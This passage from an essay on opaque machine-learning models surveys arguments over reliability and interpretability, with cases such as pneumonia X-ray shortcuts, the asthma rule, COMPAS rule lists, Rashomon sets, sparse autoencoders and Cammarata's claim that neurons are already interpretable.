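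Durán and Jongsma think that justified trust in a result still leaves open what to do about it. Suppose a reliable system finds that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once to keep the baby safe. Another has the same aim but waits for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects. Both accept the system's output, and a better explanation of it would not settle their disagreement.

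### Whether critics ask too much of machines

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan questions whether there is a "black box problem". She argues that words such as "interpretable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can tell whether a technique has made an algorithm interpretable. She also argues that people usually want interpretability for another purpose, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, so those who treat interpretability as the problem are mistaking one possible solution for the problem itself.

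A lender worried about discrimination, for instance, can compare how often its model rejects men who would have repaid with how often it rejects women who would have. It needs the model's outputs and some later repayment records, but not an explanation of *h*. It also needs a way to learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid, which is hard whatever model it uses. Krishnan's advice is sound, but it works best when the lender already knows which failure to look for.

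In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues accuse critics of opaque systems of a double standard. In 2018 a committee of the UK House of Lords called it unacceptable to deploy a system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Human officials rarely meet that standard. A loan officer may be swayed in the first few seconds by an applicant's clothes, and later sincerely explain the decision without mentioning them.

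Zerilli and colleagues support some form of right to explanations, but they disagree about the level of explanation required. Borrowing from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they distinguish explanations that cite physics, those that cite a system's design, and those that cite beliefs and desires. To explain why Mary stayed at home on Saturday, it is enough to say that she had spent too much that week and was saving for a house. A list of her brain states would be useless even if accurate. They think explanations of a machine's decisions should likewise be short and selective, and need not describe its internal workings.

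Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, restates their reasoning as two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, the demand for more transparency is mistaken. Hill replies that the worry is about the way machines are opaque, which differs from the way people are, and not about the amount of transparency. This seems right, and the difference matters in practice because people have long experience of how other people go wrong, through tiredness, say, or prejudice. A radiologist may be unable to explain a hunch, but her colleagues can be fairly sure that it did not come from a metal marker at the edge of the film.

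Scale is another difference. One doctor's odd habit affects only that doctor's patients, whereas a hundred hospitals can install the same model and repeat the same mistake. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard for two kinds of situation in which they think algorithms should be more transparent than people. The charge of a double standard therefore succeeds against critics who demand a complete account of a machine's workings, but it is much weaker against those who want to understand a machine well enough to predict where it will fail.

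### Sullivan on the link between a model and the world

Scientists also use models to understand things. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) argues that the main obstacle to this is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it models. She thinks opacity gets too much of the blame, even though a reliable prediction may seem of little use for understanding if nobody knows how the model made it.

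She argues by comparing two networks that are about equally opaque. They have similar designs and went through similar training, and nobody can follow the detailed calculations of either. One classifies photographs of moles as healthy or as melanoma, a skin cancer, and its developers reported that it did better than dermatologists. The other classifies people as gay or straight from photographs on US dating sites. Shown five photographs each of one gay and one straight person, it picked out the gay one 91% of the time for men and 83% for women.

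Doctors can still learn something from the mole classifier. They already have a lot of evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, and they use it to decide when to take a biopsy. The classifier can help them see why a particular mole needs one, and may point to visual patterns worth investigating. The researchers who built the face classifier thought it supported the theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also responded to grooming and to how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with those hormones. We can therefore learn very little from it about the causes of sexual orientation. Since both classifiers are equally opaque, Sullivan concludes that opacity cannot explain why we learn more from one than from the other.

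A third network, Deep Patient, falls somewhere in between. Researchers trained it on the medical records of about 700,000 people to predict 78 conditions. It did well overall, but had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. The researchers suspected that the network was relying partly on which tests doctors had ordered. Doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test is weak evidence that someone will develop the disease.

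The comparison shows that opacity is not the only limit on understanding, and often not the main one, but it does not show that scientists can ignore what happens inside a model. The evidence from dermatology supports the mole classifier only if the classifier responds to the signs dermatologists have studied. Sullivan grants that scientists need a rough idea of what a network responds to, which they can get from methods that highlight the most influential parts of an image.

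Researchers at the University of Washington and Stanford have since studied what melanoma classifiers respond to, as the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) describes. They used an image generator to alter pictures of moles until a classifier changed its answer, and dermatologists then described what had changed. They found that the classifiers used recognised signs such as patterns of pigment, but also doubtful ones such as the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. No body of medical evidence links colour balance to cancer.

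Sullivan's later position is closer to the critics'. In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, she argues that when a mistake would do more damage, scientists need both stronger outside evidence and more transparency about the inferences a model makes. She also notes that the mole classifier is accurate only on white skin, because of the photographs in its training data.

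### X-ray models that lost accuracy at other hospitals

The main objection to relying on tests is that a test shows only how a model performs in conditions like those of the test. A model may have learned a *shortcut*, a variable that predicts well in the training data for a reason that doesn't hold elsewhere. If the test data come from the same source as the training data, the shortcut works there too, and the model gets a high score.

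John Zech and colleagues showed this in 2018 with networks that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used about 158,000 images from three sources: the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. In three of five comparisons, a network did significantly worse on images from an outside hospital than on new images from the hospitals it had trained on. The network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

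The likely reason is that about 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. A network that can identify an image's source can therefore predict the diagnosis fairly well without using any information from the lungs. Zech and colleagues found that a network could identify the hospital more than 99.9% of the time, partly from the small metal marker that technicians place in the picture to show left and right. The researchers also calculated that a rule using only the hospital's name would have an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data, which is higher than the real network's AUC in Indiana.

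They then tested the explanation by choosing training images so that pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals. The network did about as well in Indiana as on its home data. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the score on home data went up, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. This is strong evidence for a shortcut, because only the difference in rates had changed. The size of the drop is less certain, because only around 40 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia. The true AUC there could plausibly have been from 0.745 to 0.885.

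### Models that detect recorded race

In 2022 Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported a variable that, unlike shortcuts such as the metal marker, people cannot see even after someone points it out. They trained networks to predict from medical images whether a patient's records listed the patient as Black, white or Asian, which radiologists cannot normally tell from an X-ray. On X-rays the networks had AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99, and they still did well on images from hospitals whose data was not used in training.

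Gichoya and colleagues looked for an ordinary explanation of how the networks predicted race, but did not find one. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the pattern of diseases with an AUC of 0.61. The networks could predict race from images of different parts of the body, and even from images filtered so heavily that experts could no longer recognise them as X-rays.

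The study shows that diagnostic models could use race and that a radiologist who checked the same image would not be able to tell, but it does not show that the models do use it. This difficulty differs from the one in the pneumonia study because the variable works well at other hospitals, so testing at more of them would not make it fail.

A test can miss a network's errors if the labels are biased. Suppose that 100 people are ill in each of two racial groups, and that doctors diagnosed all 100 in the first group but only 80 in the second. A network that can detect race could learn to reproduce this pattern exactly. It would miss 20 sick people, all in the second group, but score 100% on any test that used the doctors' diagnoses as the right answers.

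### Wider testing and monitoring after release

Reliabilists can accept all of this. Zech and colleagues found the drop in accuracy by testing at another hospital, which is what London recommends. Durán and Jongsma themselves say that the reliability of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, differed between a New York cancer centre and a hospital in Copenhagen. On their view, reliability is specific to a place and a use, so a new hospital should test the system again. Developers can also report error rates for each racial group, check the labels against later outcomes, and keep monitoring performance after release.

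These measures would catch many failures, but rare and serious ones are likely to get through. Durán takes up this worry from Humphreys, who pointed out that an error can be too rare to affect the statistics and still be disastrous. A system that makes a dangerous error in 1 of every 1,000 cases on average has about a 5% chance (0.999^3,000) of making none in 3,000 test cases. A test of that size with no dangerous errors therefore gives reasonable confidence only that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Used on a million patients, the system could still make hundreds of dangerous errors. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence would take about 300,000 cases without a dangerous error, and the result would hold only for patients like those in the test.

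Someone has to suffer an error before monitoring can record it. The records can also be hard to interpret, because doctors act on the system's warnings. If intensive treatment saves a patient whom the system flagged as likely to die, the warning looks like a false alarm. (A pneumonia model rated people with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had treated them so intensively.) A hospital could avoid this problem by ignoring some warnings at random, but few patients would agree to that.

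Tests do not cover conditions that nobody thought to include. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) explain that opacity makes this problem worse, because users who do not know what could make a system go wrong cannot set sensible limits on where to use it. They still believe that people can use opaque systems responsibly, provided the users have good judgment and a basic knowledge of what the system does. In one of their examples, a security system flags an unarmed person as a threat, and an operator checks the video, sees no weapon, and takes no action. Wood and Rebera admit that a person in this role may be too slow to step in, or may trust the machine too readily.

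Their example depends on the operator being able to check the answer without the system's help. Anyone can see on a video whether a person is holding a gun, but a radiologist cannot see a patient's race in an X-ray, let alone whether a network has used it. Even a careful radiologist will therefore miss that kind of error. Finding it would require someone to compare results across groups, using diagnoses that do not share the original bias, or to find out what the network is computing.

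## The view that opacity is an avoidable defect

A hospital that relies on an opaque network has to guess which errors to test for. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that designers can usually avoid this. She thinks that when a decision could seriously affect someone's life, they should build an interpretable model from the start instead of building an opaque one and explaining it afterwards. Rudin had worked on predictions in medicine, criminal justice, energy and finance, and had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box.

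Rudin calls a model interpretable if its designer has restricted its form so that people can use it, or so that it is consistent with what they know about the subject. The right restriction depends on the field. With tabular data, whose columns already have meanings such as age or income, designers often limit the number of variables, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

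### Why Rudin distrusts post-hoc explanations

Her objection is partly logical. An explanation that completely matched an opaque model's calculation would be the model, and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore differ from the model somewhere. If it agrees with the model for 90% of loan applicants, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a rejected applicant cannot tell which group they are in.

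An explanation can also match most of a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model calculates them. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend, with a linear formula. The formula depended on race, even after allowing for age and criminal history, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS does not seem to be linear, and that age and criminal history are correlated with race in her data. The race term may therefore have compensated for the formula's poor fit. If so, it would be false to say that COMPAS uses race to calculate its scores, though it could still be unfair, because a score can disadvantage a group through other variables.

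Heat maps often leave out too much, because they show which part of an image mattered but not what the network did with it. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same.

None of this should worry someone who, like Lipton, wants explanations to be informative but does not expect them to be complete. Rudin's other reason, that opacity can hide mistakes people would correct if they saw them, is harder to dismiss.

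### The pneumonia model and the asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, an American research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still decided that the networks were too risky to try on patients, and *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes their reasons.

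Another program in the project learned readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek help sooner.

To illustrate with invented numbers how the rule would cause harm, suppose that 11% of all pneumonia patients die, and that asthmatics die at a rate of 5% with intensive care but 20% at home. A model trained on the hospital's records would estimate asthmatics' risk at 5%, less than half the overall rate, because the asthmatics in those records received intensive care. If the hospital then sent asthmatics home based on that estimate, they would lose that care and die at four times the predicted rate.

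Ordinary testing would not reveal this mistake, because the asthmatics in the test data also received intensive care. Correcting the rule could even lower the model's test score. Data from other hospitals would not help if those hospitals treat asthmatics the same way. The trials on new patients that London recommends might well have exposed the problem, but only after some patients had come to harm.

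The researchers presumed that the neural networks had also learned the asthma rule, though they never saw it inside one. They knew several ways to remove it, such as training without the asthma column, but worried more about similar patterns that the rules had missed. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received unusually intensive treatment. So they chose logistic regression, in which they could correct the weight on asthma by hand, and accepted a lower AUC.

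Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's data sets with a better kind of readable model. The data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.9%) had died, and gave 46 facts about each. Their *generalized additive model* uses a curve for each fact to turn the patient's value into a risk score. It adds these scores to a baseline and to scores for ten pairs of facts, then converts the total *s* into a probability of death with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)).

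Suppose a patient's terms other than asthma add up to −2.0, which means a risk of 11.9%. If asthma contributes −0.4 (an invented figure), the total is −2.4 and the risk is 8.3%. A hospital that admits patients with a risk above 10% would send her home. A doctor can see that the asthma term is negative and set it to zero or make it positive without changing the other terms.

This readable model had an AUC of 0.858 on patients it had not trained on, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The old networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, so the readable model roughly matched them. It also revealed suspicious patterns that people on the original project had not noticed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk of death, perhaps again because such patients got earlier or more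 intensive care.

The curves are a good example of variables that nobody chose but that anyone who can read a graph can inspect. The one for age is flat until about 50, rises steeply between 66 and 90, and then levels off. In the 1990s, medical experts had divided age and the other measurements into ranges that made clinical sense. When Caruana and colleagues gave their model these ranges instead of the exact values, its AUC fell by about 0.01, so the learned variables were more useful than the experts' ranges.

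Readability only helps if somebody recognises the mistake. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted what doctors knew, and a false rule that sounded sensible might have survived. The age curve jumps slightly at 67, which Caruana and colleagues tentatively attribute to retirement, and again at 86, which they find harder to explain. Size also makes a model harder to read. Their model for predicting which patients would soon return to hospital had 4,456 terms, so they examined the six largest contributions for each of three patients instead.

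Whether a pattern is a mistake also depends on how people use the model. Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired pneumonia model good for health insurance, where the question is how patients fare under the usual treatment. But the same model needs repair before a doctor uses it to decide on treatment.

### COMPAS and a list of three rules

COMPAS uses more than 130 items of information. Rudin compares it with a much shorter model for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

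1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that the short list and COMPAS are equally accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. They have similar error rates among people who were later arrested, and also among people who were not. She gives no percentages, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate either one is.

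The list looks like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm called CORELS produced it from data. CORELS looks for the list with the smallest value of

(share of wrong predictions) + λ × (number of rules),

where the designer chooses λ. With λ at 0.01, an extra rule has to remove at least one percentage point of error to be worth including. A three-rule list that is wrong 34% of the time would score 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37. A ten-rule list that is wrong 32% of the time would score 0.32 + 0.10 = 0.42, so CORELS would prefer the shorter one. (These error rates are invented.) For the Broward County data, CORELS took less than a minute to find the best list and prove that no other list had a lower total.

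The short list has practical advantages even if it predicts no better. Clerks make typing errors when they enter the answers for COMPAS. If each of the 130 entries has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of the forms contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130). With three entries, about 3% do. Judges can also see what the short list leaves out. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, which they are supposed to consider separately.

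The comparison is weak evidence about opaque internal variables, though, because the opacity of COMPAS comes from secrecy. Experts designed it without using a standard learning algorithm. The comparison shows that a long, secret questionnaire did no better than age, sex and prior offences. Rudin's more relevant claim is that standard machine-learning methods also predict reoffending about as accurately as interpretable ones.

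### The Rashomon argument

Rudin argues that when many different models predict about equally well, at least one of them is probably readable, so an accurate readable model can exist even if nature is not simple. Breiman called the existence of many good models the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, put this formally. Let *F* be a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. Let *L*(*f*) be the average loss of model *f* on the training data, and let *f*\* be the model in *F* with the lowest loss. For a small margin θ, the *Rashomon set* is

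R(*F*, θ) = { *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + θ }.

If the best model is wrong 30% of the time and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model in the class that is wrong at most 31% of the time. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of the class that belongs to the set. If 50,000 out of a million trees qualify, the ratio is 0.05. "Model" here means a function from inputs to predictions, so two networks that combine debt and income differently internally but always make the same predictions count as one model.

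A large set could still consist entirely of complicated models, so the argument needs a further assumption. In outline, it goes as follows:

1. Assume that every complicated model in the class has a simple model close to it, where "close" means that their predictions differ by no more than some small amount δ.
2. Suppose the Rashomon set is large enough to contain a complicated model together with everything within δ of it.
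3. The simple model from the first step is then also in the Rashomon set, so it predicts almost as well as the best model.

If the set has room for four such neighbourhoods that do not overlap, it contains at least four simple models.

Semenova and colleagues proved results of this kind, and also that the simple models would do about as well on new data. They did not prove that real data sets meet the conditions, and their claim that many real data sets have large Rashomon sets is a hypothesis. In their experiments, when the Rashomon set was large, most machine-learning methods performed similarly and simple, accurate models existed. As an easy check, they suggest running several different methods to see if they do about equally well. If so, a large Rashomon set could be the reason, and a search for a simple model may be worth the effort.

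Readable formulas may still be rare among the good ones, so a search that ignores readability will seldom find one. But a designer who looks specifically for a good formula that is also readable needs only one to exist.

### Why noisy data allow many good models

Data are noisy, as the term is used here, if people with identical records can have different outcomes. For example, one borrower may lose a job and default while another with the same income and debts does not. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that noise helps explain why so many data sets about people have large Rashomon ratios.

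Suppose repayment follows exactly from the recorded inputs. An elaborate formula is wrong for 5% of borrowers and a simple one for 10%. If the margin θ is four percentage points, the simple formula is outside the Rashomon set. Now suppose chance events reverse the outcome for 20% of borrowers. On average, this makes 20% of each formula's correct predictions wrong and 20% of its wrong predictions correct, so an error rate of *e* becomes *e* + 0.2 × (1 − 2*e*). The error rates rise to 23% and 26%. The gap shrinks from five points to three, which puts the simple formula in the set.

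Noise also makes it harder to tell models apart with a limited amount of data. With 1,000 records, the elaborate formula's measured error rate would typically be off by about 0.7 percentage points without the noise and 1.3 points with it. Semenova and colleagues build their account on this second effect:

1. Noise makes a model's loss vary more from record to record. They proved this for several kinds of noise.
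2. Models that do well on the training data then tend to do worse on new data. They support this with a mathematical limit on the difference, which rises as the losses vary more.
3. Analysts notice the poor results and switch to a simpler class of models. In a simulation with four real data sets, the standard way of choosing a tree's depth picked shallower trees as the noise increased.
4. A larger share of the simpler class is close to the best model in it. They proved this for decision trees under certain assumptions and observed it on 19 data sets.

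The fourth step is weaker than it may seem. Moving to a smaller model class can raise the Rashomon ratio without increasing the number of good models. *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, a later paper focused on decision trees and linear models, addresses simplicity more directly by proving that Rashomon sets from noisy data tend to contain simpler models than the corresponding sets without noise.

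The theory guarantees much less when there is no noise. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) mentions the case in which a complicated function determines every label exactly. Simple models may then all be clearly worse than the best complicated one. This makes it hard to accept Rudin and Carlson's claim in *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) that "you can pretty much always find an accurate-yet-interpretable model". They may be right, but the theorems support only a much weaker claim.

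### Breiman's own observation turned against him

Breiman used the Rashomon effect to attack traditional statisticians. Two of them could fit different formulas to the same data, both of which passed the usual checks, and draw different conclusions about nature. He also believed that accurate models generally have to be complicated. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that the Rashomon effect undermines this belief. If many models are about equally accurate, some of them are probably simple, and a designer can pick one with little or no loss of accuracy.

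Rudin thinks Breiman saw a conflict because his simple models were poor ones. Some were linear formulas, which have to change the predicted risk by the same amount for every year of age. But the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off, a curve that an additive model can show. The others were decision trees. Breiman gave these a B for prediction, but he was grading trees built by CART, an algorithm he and three colleagues had published in 1984. CART uses shortcuts to choose its splits instead of searching for the best tree overall. Newer algorithms do search for the best tree, and can find small, accurate ones in seconds or minutes.

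This is a good criticism of Breiman's reasoning, but Rudin's essay contains no new experiments, so it does not show that better trees would have matched his random forests. His results fit her account of noise only roughly. As she would expect, the forests gained little on the diabetes data and a lot on letters and digits, where the right answer is rarely in doubt. But they also gained substantially on the glass data, where single trees made the most mistakes.

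Rudin also relies on Bruce Hoadley, the credit-scoring statistician whose company Breiman considered an exception. Hoadley found that his models with 27 to 36 characteristics all did equally well on test data. His readable scorecard also slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Rudin considers such results normal for noisy data.

She accepts that photographs and language are different. A photograph that contains a chair will always contain one, and very complex networks dominate such tasks. Her case against Breiman therefore applies to his ozone forecasts and medical records, but not to image recognition, which provides some of the best evidence for learned variables.

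### Columns that people had already chosen

Most of the successes on Rudin's side start from a table that people designed. The pneumonia records included asthma, age and 44 other facts because somebody thought them worth recording. The recidivism rules use familiar facts about a person's age, sex and record. Rudin acknowledges this and makes her main claim for structured data with "naturally meaningful features". Her examples therefore show that a model can often combine known variables in a readable way. They are much weaker evidence about tasks such as recognising digits from pixels, where the hard part is finding useful variables.

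Rudin's first reply is that if a pattern is strong enough for a black box to use, an interpretable model might find it too. For that to happen, the designer has to choose a type of model that is flexible enough to contain the pattern and restricted enough to read. This reply works well for the pneumonia curves, but it is less convincing for the faint pixel patterns in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, which people cannot recognise even when a machine has found them.

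Her other reply is a type of neural network that she helped to develop for images. To identify a bird, the network compares parts of the photograph with prototypes, which are parts of its training images, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. It then adds up the weighted similarities for each species and chooses the species with the highest total. The prototypes and similarities are part of the calculation rather than a post-hoc explanation of it. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the opaque networks they are based on. But the network also learns how to measure similarity, and that measure is still partly opaque. A birdwatcher can see that the network matched two throats, but not whether colour, texture or lighting made them match.

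### The work of finding a readable model

A designer who knows that a simple model exists still has to find it. As Semenova and colleagues note, finding the best small tree, rule list or points score is generally *NP-hard*, which means nobody knows a method guaranteed to stay fast as the problems grow. Even a points score with ten variables, each worth a whole number from −10 to 10, has 21^10 (about 17 trillion) possible versions, and a computer checking a million a second would need more than six months to try them all. Good algorithms avoid most of this work by proving that whole groups of models cannot contain the best one. According to Rudin, they can now handle points scores with a moderate number of variables in a few minutes.

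In her doctoral thesis, *In Pursuit of Simplicity*, Semenova (2024) acknowledges that building interpretable models can take significant expertise in the subject. Someone has to decide what "readable" means for doctors or judges and prepare suitable data columns. Rudin agrees and adds that many organisations have no analysts with the right training. One of her collaborators spent months trying to build a medical score by hand before an algorithm helped him.

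Rudin argues that in high-stakes decisions the labour of building a readable model costs less than a flawed model, and that it can also improve accuracy. When she worked to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. She recalls that readable models let the power engineers comment on the results, and that their comments helped her team correct the data and refine the problem. This improved the predictions more than any change of algorithm. A comparison on a fixed data set cannot measure that benefit, which would be smaller where the data are already clean.

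A company may have little reason to pay for the work of building an interpretable model. If it charges for each prediction, it could lose its income once a court can use a free three-rule list, and if its score is wrong, the defendant serves any extra years in prison. Rudin therefore proposes a rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker alternative would only require companies that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule seems easier to apply, because a regulator would not have to establish whether an equally good interpretable model exists. A company could still put little effort into testing interpretable methods, but outsiders could criticise it for doing so.

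### Readable models with bad columns

A formula that everyone can read may still be a bad one. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess designed a points score to predict which prisoners would violate parole. It added points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". The arithmetic was easy to follow, but the first category reflected somebody's low opinion of the prisoner and the second penalised people for where they came from.

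The modern rule list is also open to two objections. It predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no record, but no arrest for a woman of the same age with no record. It also predicts arrests rather than crimes, and arrests depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. Publishing the rules solves neither problem, but it lets a defendant's lawyer find the first one by reading them for a minute. To find it in an opaque model, the lawyer would need access to the model and a statistical study.

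Having many good models gives designers some freedom to drop a column they dislike. Rudin and Carlson present a small decision tree for the same task, which uses age, prior offences and juvenile record but not sex. The tree and the rule list can disagree only about people under 26 with three or fewer prior offences. If the two are about equally accurate, a court can't use accuracy to choose between them, and the prediction of whether a particular 19-year-old will be arrested may depend on which one the court happens to use.

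## The view that opacity is ignorance that research can remove

Rudin accepts that very complex networks do best on photographs and language. Many researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what a trained network's internal variables represent, expect people to learn to read those networks too. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability*, an essay from a company that develops interpretability methods, points out that researchers can already inspect every weight and every intermediate number in a network, so they have all the information but have yet to learn how to interpret it. On this view, opacity depends on what people know at a given time, and a variable can stop being opaque without any change to the network.

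The loan variable *h* has no name, but anyone can learn what it measures from its formula and a few examples. It is much less clear that people could do the same for a network with millions of such variables.

### Recovering concepts with a sparse dictionary

Superposition, the usual explanation of why single units are hard to read, causes less interference in larger layers than in the two-unit example of the first section. In a layer of 1,000 units, two patterns chosen at random typically overlap by about 0.03 (1/√1,000), so a reading of one picks up about 3% of the other. With 25 other features present, these errors partly cancel and come to about 0.16, but with 1,000 present they come to about 1, as large as the signal. A network can therefore store far more features than it has units if few of them are present at once.

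Sparse dictionary methods start from this assumption and look for the patterns that best fit it. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that researchers train on the activity of the first:

1. They run the original network on a large amount of text or many images and record the activity of its units at one layer.
2. They train the autoencoder to turn each record into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then to rebuild the record from that list. Each number says how much of one learned pattern to add. The patterns together form the dictionary.
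3. Training minimises (squared error of the rebuilt record) + λ × (total of the numbers in the list), where a larger λ produces more zeros.
4. For each pattern, they look at the inputs that produce its highest numbers and guess what concept it represents.
5. They strengthen or remove the pattern in the original network and check whether the output changes as the guess predicts.

The two-unit network stores the features P and Q as the patterns (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0.87). When only Q is present, researchers see the activities −0.5 and 0.87. To rebuild them, a dictionary with a separate pattern for each unit would need 0.5 of (−1, 0) and 0.87 of (0, 1), a total of 1.37. A dictionary that contained Q's pattern would need a total of 1. Both rebuild the activities exactly, but the penalty is lower for the smaller total, so training favors the dictionary that contains Q's pattern.

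The same arithmetic can also produce misleading dictionary entries. When P and Q are both present, the activities are 0.5 and 0.87. Rebuilding them from P and Q takes a total of 2, but a single pattern for the combination would take only 1. If P and Q usually occur together, the dictionary may end up with an entry for "P and Q" that the network itself does not use.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) is a good example of the method working. Researchers had found units in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, that respond to curves at various angles, but some angles were missing. A sparse autoencoder found additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the set, and it also split some mixed units into simpler features. The result is convincing because researchers already knew which detectors were missing.

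Dictionaries for language models have been less faithful. If researchers replace the activity at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, the model predicts text worse. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that the damaged model usually did no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He thought many people had missed this because researchers reported the loss on a scale that made the damage look small. A dictionary might capture only half of a model's features, or a tenth, and still raise the loss by only a fraction of a unit. Following a calculation through several layers requires several dictionaries, and their errors can add up.

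Partly for such reasons, the field has split over how much to attempt. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to solving specific safety problems. The team had also published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the original goal of understanding networks fully, and cites progress in finding simpler and more faithful accounts of their calculations. Researchers at Anthropic were still developing new kinds of sparse autoencoder in June 2026 (*Circuits Updates*, 2026).

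### Cammarata's claim that networks are already orderly

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had helped start this field, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of it rested on a mistake. Cammarata wrote that researchers do not need to untangle networks before studying them, because most individual units (called neurons) already have one understandable job.

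Cammarata was contradicting some well-known results, including those of a project he had started himself. In 2023, researchers on that project used the language model GPT-4 to write short explanations of the 307,000 neurons in an older model, GPT-2. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of the neurons, or 1.7%.

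In the image model InceptionV1, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret, which researchers had attributed to superposition. Cammarata trained versions with newer design features that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. With the model size and training data unchanged, he found 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were the cause, smaller networks should have packed unrelated things into the same neurons. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general, which larger networks divided into kinds of car.

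Cammarata also reinterprets two famous examples. One InceptionV1 neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now says the neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of *MIT Technology Review*'s coverage. He and Chris Olah found the other example in 2019, when a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons so that later layers could recover it. He now says no later layer uses that combination.

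He estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained, based on preliminary checks of one model, Qwen3-32B. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. He thinks many apparent mixtures of jobs arise because a neuron's job grows during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

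Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that his percentages depend on what counts as a single function and how much weak activity to include. This is a serious limitation, because a determined interpreter can find a link between almost any two things. A better test of a description is whether it predicts the neuron's later activity.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study that Cammarata co-wrote, reports tests of this kind on another language model. AI agents described each neuron, and a second model used the description to judge whether the neuron would respond to a passage. The second model was right 95% of the time, but the comparison was with random text, which makes the task fairly easy. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activity with values predicted from the description.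 This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have undone. The researchers accept that some neurons have unrelated functions.

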